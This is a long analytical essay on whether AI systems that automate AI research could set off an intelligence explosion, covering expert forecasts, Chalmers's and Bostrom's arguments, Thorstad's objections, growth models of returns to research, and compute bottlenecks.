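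A related weakness is sample efficiency, or how much a learner gets out of each example. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise much worse than people. He expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years.

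In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used more computation to reach the same loss with about a fifth of the data, partly by averaging the predictions of several networks. That is progress, but it is small compared with a gap of 150,000 to one. A developer needs to train a model only once and can then run any number of copies, so the gap matters less than its size suggests. It matters most in new fields, where data are scarce and nobody can generate more by computer.

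### Surveys and forecasts

For a report in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics. Of these, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Respondents were not asked when they expected AGI, so the result does not show that it is far off, though people often cite it as evidence of that. Someone who expected one more invention in 2028 and AGI in 2030 would have answered with the majority. It is also unclear whether reasoning models, which were only months old, counted as a current approach.

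Small changes in a question's wording can shift the dates researchers forecast by decades. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked half of them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. It asked the others when machines could do every occupation, and the 50 percent date was 2116. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so either date alone is weak evidence. The forecast for the first question had been 2060 in the previous year's survey, and ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

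In newer results, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts gave an 80 percent chance that AGI will exist before 2100. Assuming that it does, their median date was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, was 2047. Under the institute's demanding definition, an AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

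Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, gave much earlier dates in July 2026. About 1,800 people expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028. To qualify, a system must, among other things, pass a Turing test, do well on a school maths exam and learn an old video game from less than 100 hours of play. About 1,900 people expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. That system must also assemble a complicated model car with a robot, so the four-year gap is partly a forecast about robotics.

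Past forecasts have failed in both directions. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to do any work a person can within twenty years. More recent forecasts have mostly been too cautious, at least about benchmarks. In 2021, forecasters predicted that by June 2022 the best model would solve 13 percent of MATH, a set of competition problems, but it solved 50 percent. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, notes that many prominent claims about what AI can't do have quickly turned out false. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks its median expert still substantially underestimates progress.

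The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In the scenario, models can do tasks of several months by late 2026, measured on a scale like METR's. Naam calculates that this is more than 100 times too long for real research tasks, though the project had warned that results on such a scale could differ from those on real tasks. The project has since revised its forecasts, and in April 2026 it estimated that the length of tasks models can do doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

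Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that many forecasters moved their predicted dates forward, to earlier ones, in November 2026, after METR reported on AI research inside Anthropic. METR estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Naam drew the opposite conclusion that month from the data on real tasks.

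A month-long horizon in 2027 or 2028 is a plausible projection for software tasks with a clear test of success. There is no comparable trend to project for the work that a project leader does over a year, and METR's Matt Putz, who co-wrote its November results, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

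## Whether human-level machines would build ever better ones

The third step of the argument from GPT-4 is that AGI, if it arrives, would set off an intelligence explosion. Good defended this step in a few sentences. In 2010, Chalmers spelled out the assumptions behind his defense, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which assumption is wrong.

### The argument premise by premise

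Chalmers calls a machine AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than any person. He calls it AI++ if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

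He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion could be true even if nothing as sudden as an explosion happened. Every line of the argument also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. He measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, so his argument doesn't depend on whether the machines think as people do.

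The step from human-level AI to AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than humans, depends on what David Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. A perfect simulation of a brain would be only as intelligent as the brain. Machine learning looks more promising, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that a small extension is enough to get from AI to AI+, and that more intelligent systems would find new methods.

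He gets from AI+ to AI++ by repeating one step. Suppose people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves, it builds one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. The 49th machine is then more than 100 times as intelligent as people. This assumes that whenever intelligence rises by some percentage, skill at designing intelligent machines rises in proportion, which he calls the proportionality thesis.

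Without that thesis, machines could keep building better machines without an intelligence explosion. Suppose the *n*th generation is 10/*n* percent more intelligent than the one before it, so that the gains are 10 percent, then 5, then 3.3, and so on. Intelligence would grow without limit, but a hundredfold increase would take more than 10<sup>19</sup> generations.

A teacher once parodied Good's argument. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion", which hardly anyone expects. A teacher who is 10 percent better doesn't produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and the brain limits how much any pupil can learn. Good's argument has the same form, so it needs a reason to think designing machines is different.

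Chalmers offers Alan Turing as evidence for the thesis. He says that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that the thesis still holds after dozens of rounds of improvement. Thorstad adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer.

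Both objections are sound. They leave the proportionality thesis with little support, though they don't refute it. Chalmers thinks the prospects for a full explosion may depend largely on this thesis, and he was disappointed that none of the 26 published commentaries on his article focused on it.

### Design effort divided by resistance

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats the same problem as a matter of speed:

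rate of improvement = design effort / resistance

Design effort, which Bostrom calls "optimization power", is the amount of work, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the system. Resistance, which he calls "recalcitrance", is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If the system does its own design work and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, how fast its intelligence grows depends on how resistance changes.

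| As intelligence rises, resistance | Intelligence grows |
|---|---|
| falls in inverse proportion | faster and faster, towards infinity at a fixed date |
| stays constant | exponentially |
| rises in proportion | by the same amount each year |

Bostrom's explosive model uses the falling resistance of the top row. If the developers' effort stays constant and the system's own effort starts out equal to theirs, intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and would become infinite at 18 months.

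Bostrom bases the assumption about resistance on progress in software and on Moore's law, the observation that chip capacity doubles about every two years. If capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort, each period adds twice as much capacity as the one before for the same work, so resistance halves with every doubling.

Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant. Economists estimate that the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. This matters less than he suggests, because the number of transistors on a chip, doubling every two years, rose about three-million-fold over the same period. If chips had done the designing, with effort proportional to their transistors, the effort would have grown far more than 18-fold and Moore's law would have sped up.

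His other, more damaging objection is that a fall in the effort per transistor doesn't imply a fall in the effort per unit of intelligence. By 2022 the best circuits had about 33 million times as many transistors as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

### Human-level intelligence has not exploded so far

People, who have human-level intelligence by definition, have worked on AI since the 1950s and made a great deal of progress without an explosion. This counts against the claim that a machine need only *match* people to set one off. It doesn't contradict Chalmers, because in his sequence people design the first AI+, and the rapid climb begins only after that. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* similarly argues that a large but finite number of human-level AIs at a large but finite number of workstations would produce progress, but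 probably not a singularity.

The usual reply is that machines would have advantages over people. A person takes about twenty years to raise and educate, and nobody can duplicate an expert, whereas software is easy to copy and modify and can run in parallel or on faster hardware. This is a good reply, but most of these advantages don't depend on superior intelligence. Ten thousand copies of a competent engineer would finish more work than one, but each would be only as capable as the original, and they may all share the same blind spots, which a varied human team would not.

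Running a model faster is slightly different from running more copies of it. Ten copies can't always finish a ten-month chain of reasoning in one month, because later steps depend on earlier ones, but one copy running ten times as fast can. The faster copy still only produces the same ideas sooner. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, therefore separates a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises far beyond the human level.

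A speed explosion could in principle happen without any machine becoming more intelligent than a person. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described one in 1985, and Yudkowsky later condensed the argument. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once machines are the designers, the first doubling takes two years, but they then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, when speed would become infinite. Infinite speed is physically impossible, and long before that point, the doublings would stay on schedule only if chip factories kept pace with the designers.

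A company could copy its best researcher rather than hire average ones. This would raise the quality of its staff as well as their number, but nobody would be better than the original. Further improvement requires machines that have better ideas than any person, and copying alone doesn't produce such machines.

Chalmers thinks numbers and speed could nevertheless come close to AI++. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, which is about 158 million times as fast. But much of the project was building and running plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking could not have sped up those plants by anything like that factor. More copies and faster thinking help AI research to the extent that researchers spend their time thinking rather than waiting for results.

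### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues against a strong form of the singularity hypothesis. He defines it as the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence makes sense as a concept and that machines may approach the human level. But he doubts that growth would keep accelerating, because many processes accelerate for a while and then slow down. World population growth, for example, sped up and then slowed, although a well-known 1960 projection had the population becoming infinite in 2026.

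He starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. How extraordinary this claim is depends on what it is compared with. Hutter cites the economist Robin Hanson, who estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. On this account, growth has sped up enormously before, but only twice. Every recursive process in the Earth's history has eventually hit a limit, as *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* observes, but some of those limits were a long way off. The microbes that evolved photosynthesis filled the atmosphere with oxygen before they reached theirs.

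Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Rich countries spent over 60 percent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but the growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the slow fish get caught first. Machines would face the same difficulty because it lies in the problem, not in the researcher.

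Riley Harris summarised the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, and a commenter replied that standard models of economic growth predict accelerating growth even when ideas get harder to find. This happens if AI can do most work and the proceeds can pay for more AI workers, because the number of researchers then grows fast enough to make up for the harder problems. According to another comment defending the paper, it treats diminishing returns as one reason for doubt, not as a decisive obstacle. So the two sides agree that diminishing returns don't settle the matter. The answer depends on whether research effort grows faster than the problems get harder, which has to be measured.

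Bottlenecks limit how much machines can speed up the work. If they can speed up nine-tenths of it without limit and the remaining tenth not at all, the whole becomes at most ten times as fast. One commenter argued that developers can often replace a scarce input with a different one. A company that runs short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computation to generate more. This stops working when every substitute requires the same scarce chips.

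An explosion could still achieve a lot despite the bottleneck in this example. At ten times the present speed, ten years of AI progress would fit into one. If a bottleneck affected half the work, the speed could at most double.

Thorstad also appeals to physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, the heat from packing them closer is hard to remove, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that physics limits intelligence, but he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought people close to that limit. Chalmers is probably right about the ultimate limit, but the supply of electricity and factories matters more over the next ten years.

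Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, researchers found that exponential increases in computation had produced only linear gains in performance. At least in chess, this result depends on the scale. Every 400 rating points multiply the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers's argument also depends on the scale. He admits that if it succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so he restricts it to measures that fit our intuitions. But we can hardly tell by intuition what "twice as intelligent as Einstein" means.

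The objections succeed against an explosion that continues all the way to godlike intelligence, because nobody has given good evidence that growth would last that long. They are much weaker against a short burst of growth. Thorstad himself allows that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten progress "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but argues that recursive self-improvement could credibly change what foundation models can do, in ways that matter for safety, within a short time. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as language models, that developers adapt to many uses.

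The weaker claim requires only a few rounds of improvement, so the proportionality thesis doesn't have to hold indefinitely. But current models must still be able to make those improvements.

### Language models have uneven abilities

Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at *every* intellectual activity, so by definition it is better at designing machines. That reasoning doesn't apply to language models, because their abilities are uneven. GPT-4 passed the bar exam but made mistakes in simple arithmetic. GPT-6 Astra has solved nearly all the hardest problems in FrontierMath, but when METR had recent models design new tests for AI systems, even the better tests were only borderline acceptable. One can't infer that a model is good at AI research from its high average performance or its excellence in another field. Thorstad's point about Turing's contemporaries applies here too.

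Nor does a gap elsewhere rule out an explosion. Chalmers gives a version of his argument that never mentions intelligence. It needs some ability, which he calls G, that satisfies two conditions:

- People can create systems that have more of G than they have themselves.
- Any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.

G will then explode, and any ability that depends closely enough on G will rise with it. He suggests that G could be programming ability. A system could meet both conditions without being an AGI.

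For language models, the first condition looks close to true of programming. The second is doubtful, because a better programmer doesn't necessarily build a better language model. Developers also have to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. If those decisions are the main limit on progress, a system that writes flawless code will speed it up only a little. AI research as a whole is a better candidate for G, but the models are weaker at it and their skill is much harder to measure.

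The other abilities might not follow either. Chalmers regards this as an open question, though he notes that G need only make a system good at building other systems that are good at, say, medicine, rather than good at medicine itself. An AI researcher with no medical skill might build such a system, provided that somebody has the data needed to learn medicine.

Improvement can also begin before any system reaches the human level overall. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes AI companies that already use models in their own research, and a scenario in which those models do the job of a junior engineer, then a mid-level one, and keep improving. In this scenario, each improvement makes research a bit faster, and the effect grows as people hand over more of the work, so no single day marks the arrival of AGI and the start of an explosion.

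### Whether training is an extendible method

Chalmers guessed in 2010 that machine learning would be extendible, and the history of language models so far supports his guess. Developers have improved on GPT-4 many times, first with larger training runs and later with reinforcement learning. But these improvements have not been easy. Under DeepMind's scaling law, using a hundred times as much computation lowers a model's loss only slightly. Thorstad notes that such curves fall short of the proportionality the argument for an intelligence explosion requires. The curves show what more computation achieves with a fixed method, though, and an AI researcher would also look for better methods.

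Past progress also came from people with rapidly growing budgets, so we can't infer from it how far the method would extend if the amount of research grew but the number of chips did not. That is an empirical question that definitions of intelligence can't settle.

The time and chips needed for training also weaken the argument from copying. A company can copy a finished model in minutes, but training its successor can take months and uses chips that could otherwise run copies of the current model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time needed for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time, and describes it as a neglected limit. Growth towards infinity at a fixed date is possible only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

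If each generation of machines is 10 percent better than the last, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations. At three months per generation, they take just over 12 years. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, all 49 fit into two years. Only the second case would look like an explosion, although the gain per generation is the same in both.

Some improvements don't require training a new model from scratch. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's harness features than with the standard harness, so better software around a model can greatly improve its performance. Developers can also train an existing model a little further at much lower cost than starting again. Such changes could shorten the generation time considerably, but nobody knows how many are possible before further progress requires a better underlying model.

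A model can produce unlimited text, so it could write the training material for its successor. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that the successor will be different, but not necessarily better. Training on a model's own output can be useful, neutral or destructive. For an explosion, the change has to improve the process that produces further improvements. A model might do this by writing harder problems, checking the answers and passing on only the correct ones. If it passes on its mistakes, the next model will learn them.

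## When self-improvement speeds up and when it slows down

AI progress speeds up only if research effort grows faster than research problems get harder. Economists work out how fast it must grow using a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in general.

### A growth model for software

Let *A* be software efficiency. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally capable model. Let *R* be research input, the amount of research under way at one time. Leaving out a constant, the model is:

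growth rate of *A* = *R*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sup>−*β*</sup>

The exponent *λ* describes how much extra research helps. If *λ* is 1, doubling the amount of research doubles the growth rate. If *λ* is 0.5, doubling it raises the growth rate by only 41 percent. *λ* can be below 1 because, for example, researchers who work at the same time often duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* describes how quickly the problems get harder. If *β* is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate from a given amount of research.

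While people do the research, *R* depends on how many of them the companies can hire. If AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, every doubling of *A* doubles the number of AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>, so growth accelerates only if *λ* is greater than *β*, which means *r* = *λ*/*β* is greater than 1. This ratio, the returns to research, is how many times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles.

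Here is how the model behaves when *β* is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months:

| | *λ* = 0.8 | *λ* = 1 | *λ* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, *r* | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 1.15 times | the same | 0.87 times |
| Time for 10 doublings | 242 months | 120 months | 70 months |
| Time for 20 doublings | 1,211 months | 240 months | 87 months |

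When *λ* is 1.2, keeping growth steady would take 1.78 times as much research after each doubling. The number of AI researchers has doubled, which is more than enough, so growth speeds up. When *λ* is 0.8, it would take 2.38 times as much research, so doubling the number of researchers is not enough and growth slows. Software keeps improving, but the tenth doubling is complete only after 20 years.

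*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as people and chips. The paper points out that full automation does not guarantee it. If *r* is below 1, a company could hand all its AI research to machines and still see progress slow down. Good did not allow for this possibility when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

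Problems get harder equally fast in all three columns of the table, so evidence that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't rule out acceleration. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about 4 times, which gives an *r* of about 5 for Moore's law. Chip progress still didn't explode, because people did the research, not the chips.

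A *λ* of 1.2 helps show how the model works, but economists usually assume that *λ* is at most 1. An *r* of 1.2 is still possible, for instance if *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5. Each doubling then takes 93% as long as the last, so growth accelerates much more gently. The value of *r* determines whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly.

### Why nothing becomes infinite

When *λ* is 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that even infinitely many of them add up to only about 93 months. At that point the model gives software infinite efficiency, which is impossible because every calculation takes some computation. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, probably no one in the field takes the infinite result literally. The usual view is that the model stops fitting at some point before that date but may fit well until it does, just as exponential growth can describe the early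 spread of something that later levels off. If software could become a thousand times as efficient before reaching its limit, the model could describe roughly the first 70 months.

The model also treats improvement as continuous, but designing, training and testing each new system takes time. Suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. With *λ* at 1.2, growth reaches this limit after 18 doublings, or about 85 months, when software is about 260,000 times as efficient as at the start. Efficiency then doubles once a month, which is still extremely fast, but the growth rate no longer rises.

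Growth can keep accelerating forever without reaching infinity at a fixed date. If every cycle of self-improvement adds the square of the current level, 2 becomes 6, then 42, then 1,806. As long as cycles have a minimum length, only a limited number fit before any date, so the level is always finite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that this kind of growth is more likely than growth that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

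The model is also limited because *A* measures how efficiently a system runs, not how intelligent it is. An explosion in *A* would mean a huge number of AI researchers, each only as capable as the first. One can treat this as a minimum, since the researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, but only if there is enough hardware to test their ideas.

### The compute bottleneck

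AI systems that do research need chips for their experiments as well as chips to run on. Economists model this by making research input depend on both the number of researchers, *L*, and the hardware for experiments, *K*. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one can replace the other. If *σ* is above 1, enough researchers can make up for almost any shortage of hardware, perhaps by designing better experiments and running fewer of them. If *σ* is below 1, the scarcer input limits research, however much there is of the other.

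If the two inputs have equal weight and *σ* is 0.5, the formula is:

*R* = 2 / (1/*K* + 1/*L*)

Set *K* and *L* to 1 at the start, so that *R* is also 1. If the hardware stays fixed and the number of researchers grows without limit, 1/*L* shrinks to zero and *R* rises to 2. Unlimited researchers therefore only double research input. The results for other values of *σ* are very different:

| Researchers, with hardware fixed | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
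|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 times the research input | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times as many | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | unlimited | unlimited |

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives a rough guess that human-level AI could in effect multiply the number of people working on AI by about 100. With *σ* at 0.5, that increase would less than double the amount of research. After that, further gains in *A* would barely increase *R* while the problems kept getting harder, so growth would slow even if *r* were well above 1.

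A value of *σ* below 1 can still allow a great deal of acceleration before hardware becomes the limit. At 0.9, an explosion in the mathematical sense would be impossible, but unlimited researchers could raise research input as much as 512-fold.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each, they estimated the number of employees, their pay, the price of computation and the amount of computation used for research.

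They assume that companies try to do their research as cheaply as possible. If computation can easily replace researchers, a company will buy much more computation per employee when its price falls relative to wages. The elasticity is the percentage by which computation per employee rises when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computation.

In the baseline version of the model, the estimate of *σ* was 2.58, which means researchers and computation could easily replace each other. In another version, which counts experiments on models close in size to the best ones, the estimate was −0.10. *σ* can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra researchers don't help without extra experiments.

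The difference comes from what the companies are assumed to be buying. Over the period, they spent more on computation relative to wages. If research needs computation in general, that computation is probably replacing labor, because its share of spending grew even though each unit became much cheaper. If research needs experiments near the size of the best models, the same spending supports the opposite conclusion. The best models grew so fast that these experiments became more expensive, even relative to wages, and companies that still spent a larger share on them evidently couldn't do without them.

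Neither estimate is strong, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computation most of the companies spent on research. They assumed that it was always one-third of what the companies used for training. A different but constant ratio would not change the estimates, but if the ratio changed over time, both could be wrong, and they warn that the experiments version could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024, which makes the assumed ratio look doubtful.

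The baseline result is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. When Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, *σ* fell to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. When they calculated the price of computation differently, it fell to 0.89. They describe the results of all their checks as similar, but a *σ* below 1 means that hardware eventually becomes a limit.

The speed of self-improvement depends heavily on how well small experiments predict what large models will do. If researchers can learn what they need from a model a thousandth of the size, the hardware for one full-size experiment can run a thousand small ones. As long as that ratio stays fixed, this is a one-time gain, and hardware still limits the number of experiments. An AI system that kept getting better at learning from small experiments would loosen that limit further with each improvement.

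A company could measure *σ* much more directly by randomly assigning extra staff to some teams and extra computation to others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but note that it would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation or both.

### The case for a software explosion

Tom Davidson has been one of the main proponents of the idea that software progress alone could drive an intelligence explosion. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that AI systems doing AI research could improve software fast enough to overcome diminishing returns. They think *r* in the growth model may well be above 1.

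They assume that AI can do all of the research. Forethought, which published their work, describes systems that handle the whole development cycle, from choosing research questions and designing experiments to building and testing new systems. If people still have to choose the experiments, the number of researchers who can do so doesn't rise with *A*, and the condition *r* > 1 no longer guarantees acceleration.

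The evidence about *r* is inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu report that Ege Erdil and colleagues found in a 2024 study that *r* could be above 1, but their evidence was imperfect and varied by field. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that *r* is about 1. They assume that software efficiency and research input both tripled every year, so each doubling of research input came with one doubling of efficiency.

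That estimate is very sensitive to the data. The research they review puts annual efficiency gains anywhere from 1.5-fold, for small models, to 10-fold. If research input triples every year, *r* would be about 0.4 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end. Research input may also be growing much faster now than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research input is growing faster for the same progress, *r* would be lower.

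It is also unclear whether past gains in efficiency would have happened on fixed hardware. Better algorithms have tended to help large models more than small ones, according to work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that Cunningham and colleagues discuss. At the extreme, new algorithms would help only while training runs kept growing, and a brilliant AI researcher with a fixed number of chips would soon get stuck. But perhaps people found algorithms suited to larger models because they expected models to grow. If they expected the supply of chips to stop growing, they might look for different algorithms.

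Two other obstacles are the months it takes to train a system from scratch and the computation that experiments require. Eth and Davidson think there are ways around both. Better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient in the past, so AI systems could keep shortening them. This is plausible, but a company has to choose how to use the savings. If it trains more capable models with the same amount of computation, an experiment on one of them takes as much computation as before.

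Forethought's chip-design loop would improve the hardware, and its chip-production loop would expand it. More capable AI also brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. These loops could remove the compute bottleneck, but they would probably work more slowly than the software loop because factories and power stations take time to build.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop as it is today, with people still doing much of the research. They multiply three quantities:

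- the returns to research, *r*;
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when software becomes more efficient.

If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates by itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They base this figure on how scores rise with training computation, assuming that efficiency has the same effect. With *r* at 1, the product reaches 1 if those 4.5 points double the research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point. Switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, would therefore have to raise research productivity at Anthropic by about 15 percent.

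The actual increase seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made programmers faster at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency increases research effort by about 48 percent, but the increase would have to be 100 percent.

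So they conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration isn't happening yet, though they expect the loop is getting stronger. The 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and models probably add more to research now than they did at the start. The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain. If efficiency grows 10-fold a year and *r* is therefore 2.1, the threshold drops to about 7 percent per point, which the 9 percent would exceed. In notes for METR (2026), two members of the team call the calculation "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

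The calculation may also fail to capture an acceleration that soon ends. For example, if AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half of the training computation, efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less with inventing new designs. They therefore think short growth spurts are likely. An acceleration could also stay confined to mathematics, programming and AI research, while other work progressed at its old pace.

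Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects very rapid progress but no sudden explosion. He concedes that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he wants better data.

Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* lists the assumptions behind Naam's view: agents in OpenAI's data automate only short pieces of research, each gain in capability speeds up research by less because of diminishing returns, and further acceleration would need exponentially more computation and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress had accelerated. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion from a growth model in which ideas in AI research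 are probably getting harder to find, though this can happen even when *r* is above 1.

Much of the gap between the two estimates could come from how much AI has actually sped up research. The formula used by Cunningham and colleagues implies that the loop would have to be about 1.8 times stronger if the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is right. If research effort rose by only 30 to 60 percent over the same 16 points, the loop would have to be 5 to 9 times stronger, which is close to Naam's range. The smaller gain is plausible because people are poor judges of their own productivity.

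In its November report on Anthropic, METR disputes Naam's claim that progress has not accelerated. According to Smith, METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic, but outsiders can't check much of the data. Dwarkesh Patel's reply to Naam is that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which models suddenly became excellent, with many fairly easy discoveries that someone persistent enough to try everything could make. If so, the current pace of self-improvement is a poor predictor of next year's pace. The comparison with mathematics is weakest for ideas that can be tested only with a long and expensive training run.

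Naam makes a strong case that an explosion is not already under way, since even the generous figure is too low for one on the most widely used estimates. The case is much weaker as a forecast. The loop had almost no strength before 2025, so its current strength is a poor guide to how strong it will be once AI can do whole research projects.

### A faster pace is not an explosion

Suppose software efficiency doubles once a year, and then new AI tools make all research ten times as fast. Efficiency now doubles every 1.2 months, so one year brings ten years' worth of progress at the old pace. If research stays at that speed, the next year also brings ten years' worth. In an explosion, the first year's progress would speed up research further, so the second year would bring even more.

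A one-time jump in research speed can still produce more progress than an acceleration for a long time. If research suddenly becomes ten times as fast and *λ* is 0.8, with *β* at 1 as before, progress then slows, but the first ten doublings take only 24 months. Without the initial jump, ten doublings take 70 months even when *λ* is 1.2 and growth accelerates. This is why Davidson and Houlden, in a follow-up to Eth and Davidson's work, model the initial jump separately from *r*. They also estimate how far software is from its limits, because an acceleration that starts close to those limits won't last.

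Estimates of the jump vary widely. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* mentions research, based on interviews with AI researchers, that found automation could make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. Davidson thinks capabilities could increase a thousandfold within a year. Either jump would leave people little time to react, but progress would not necessarily keep speeding up afterwards.

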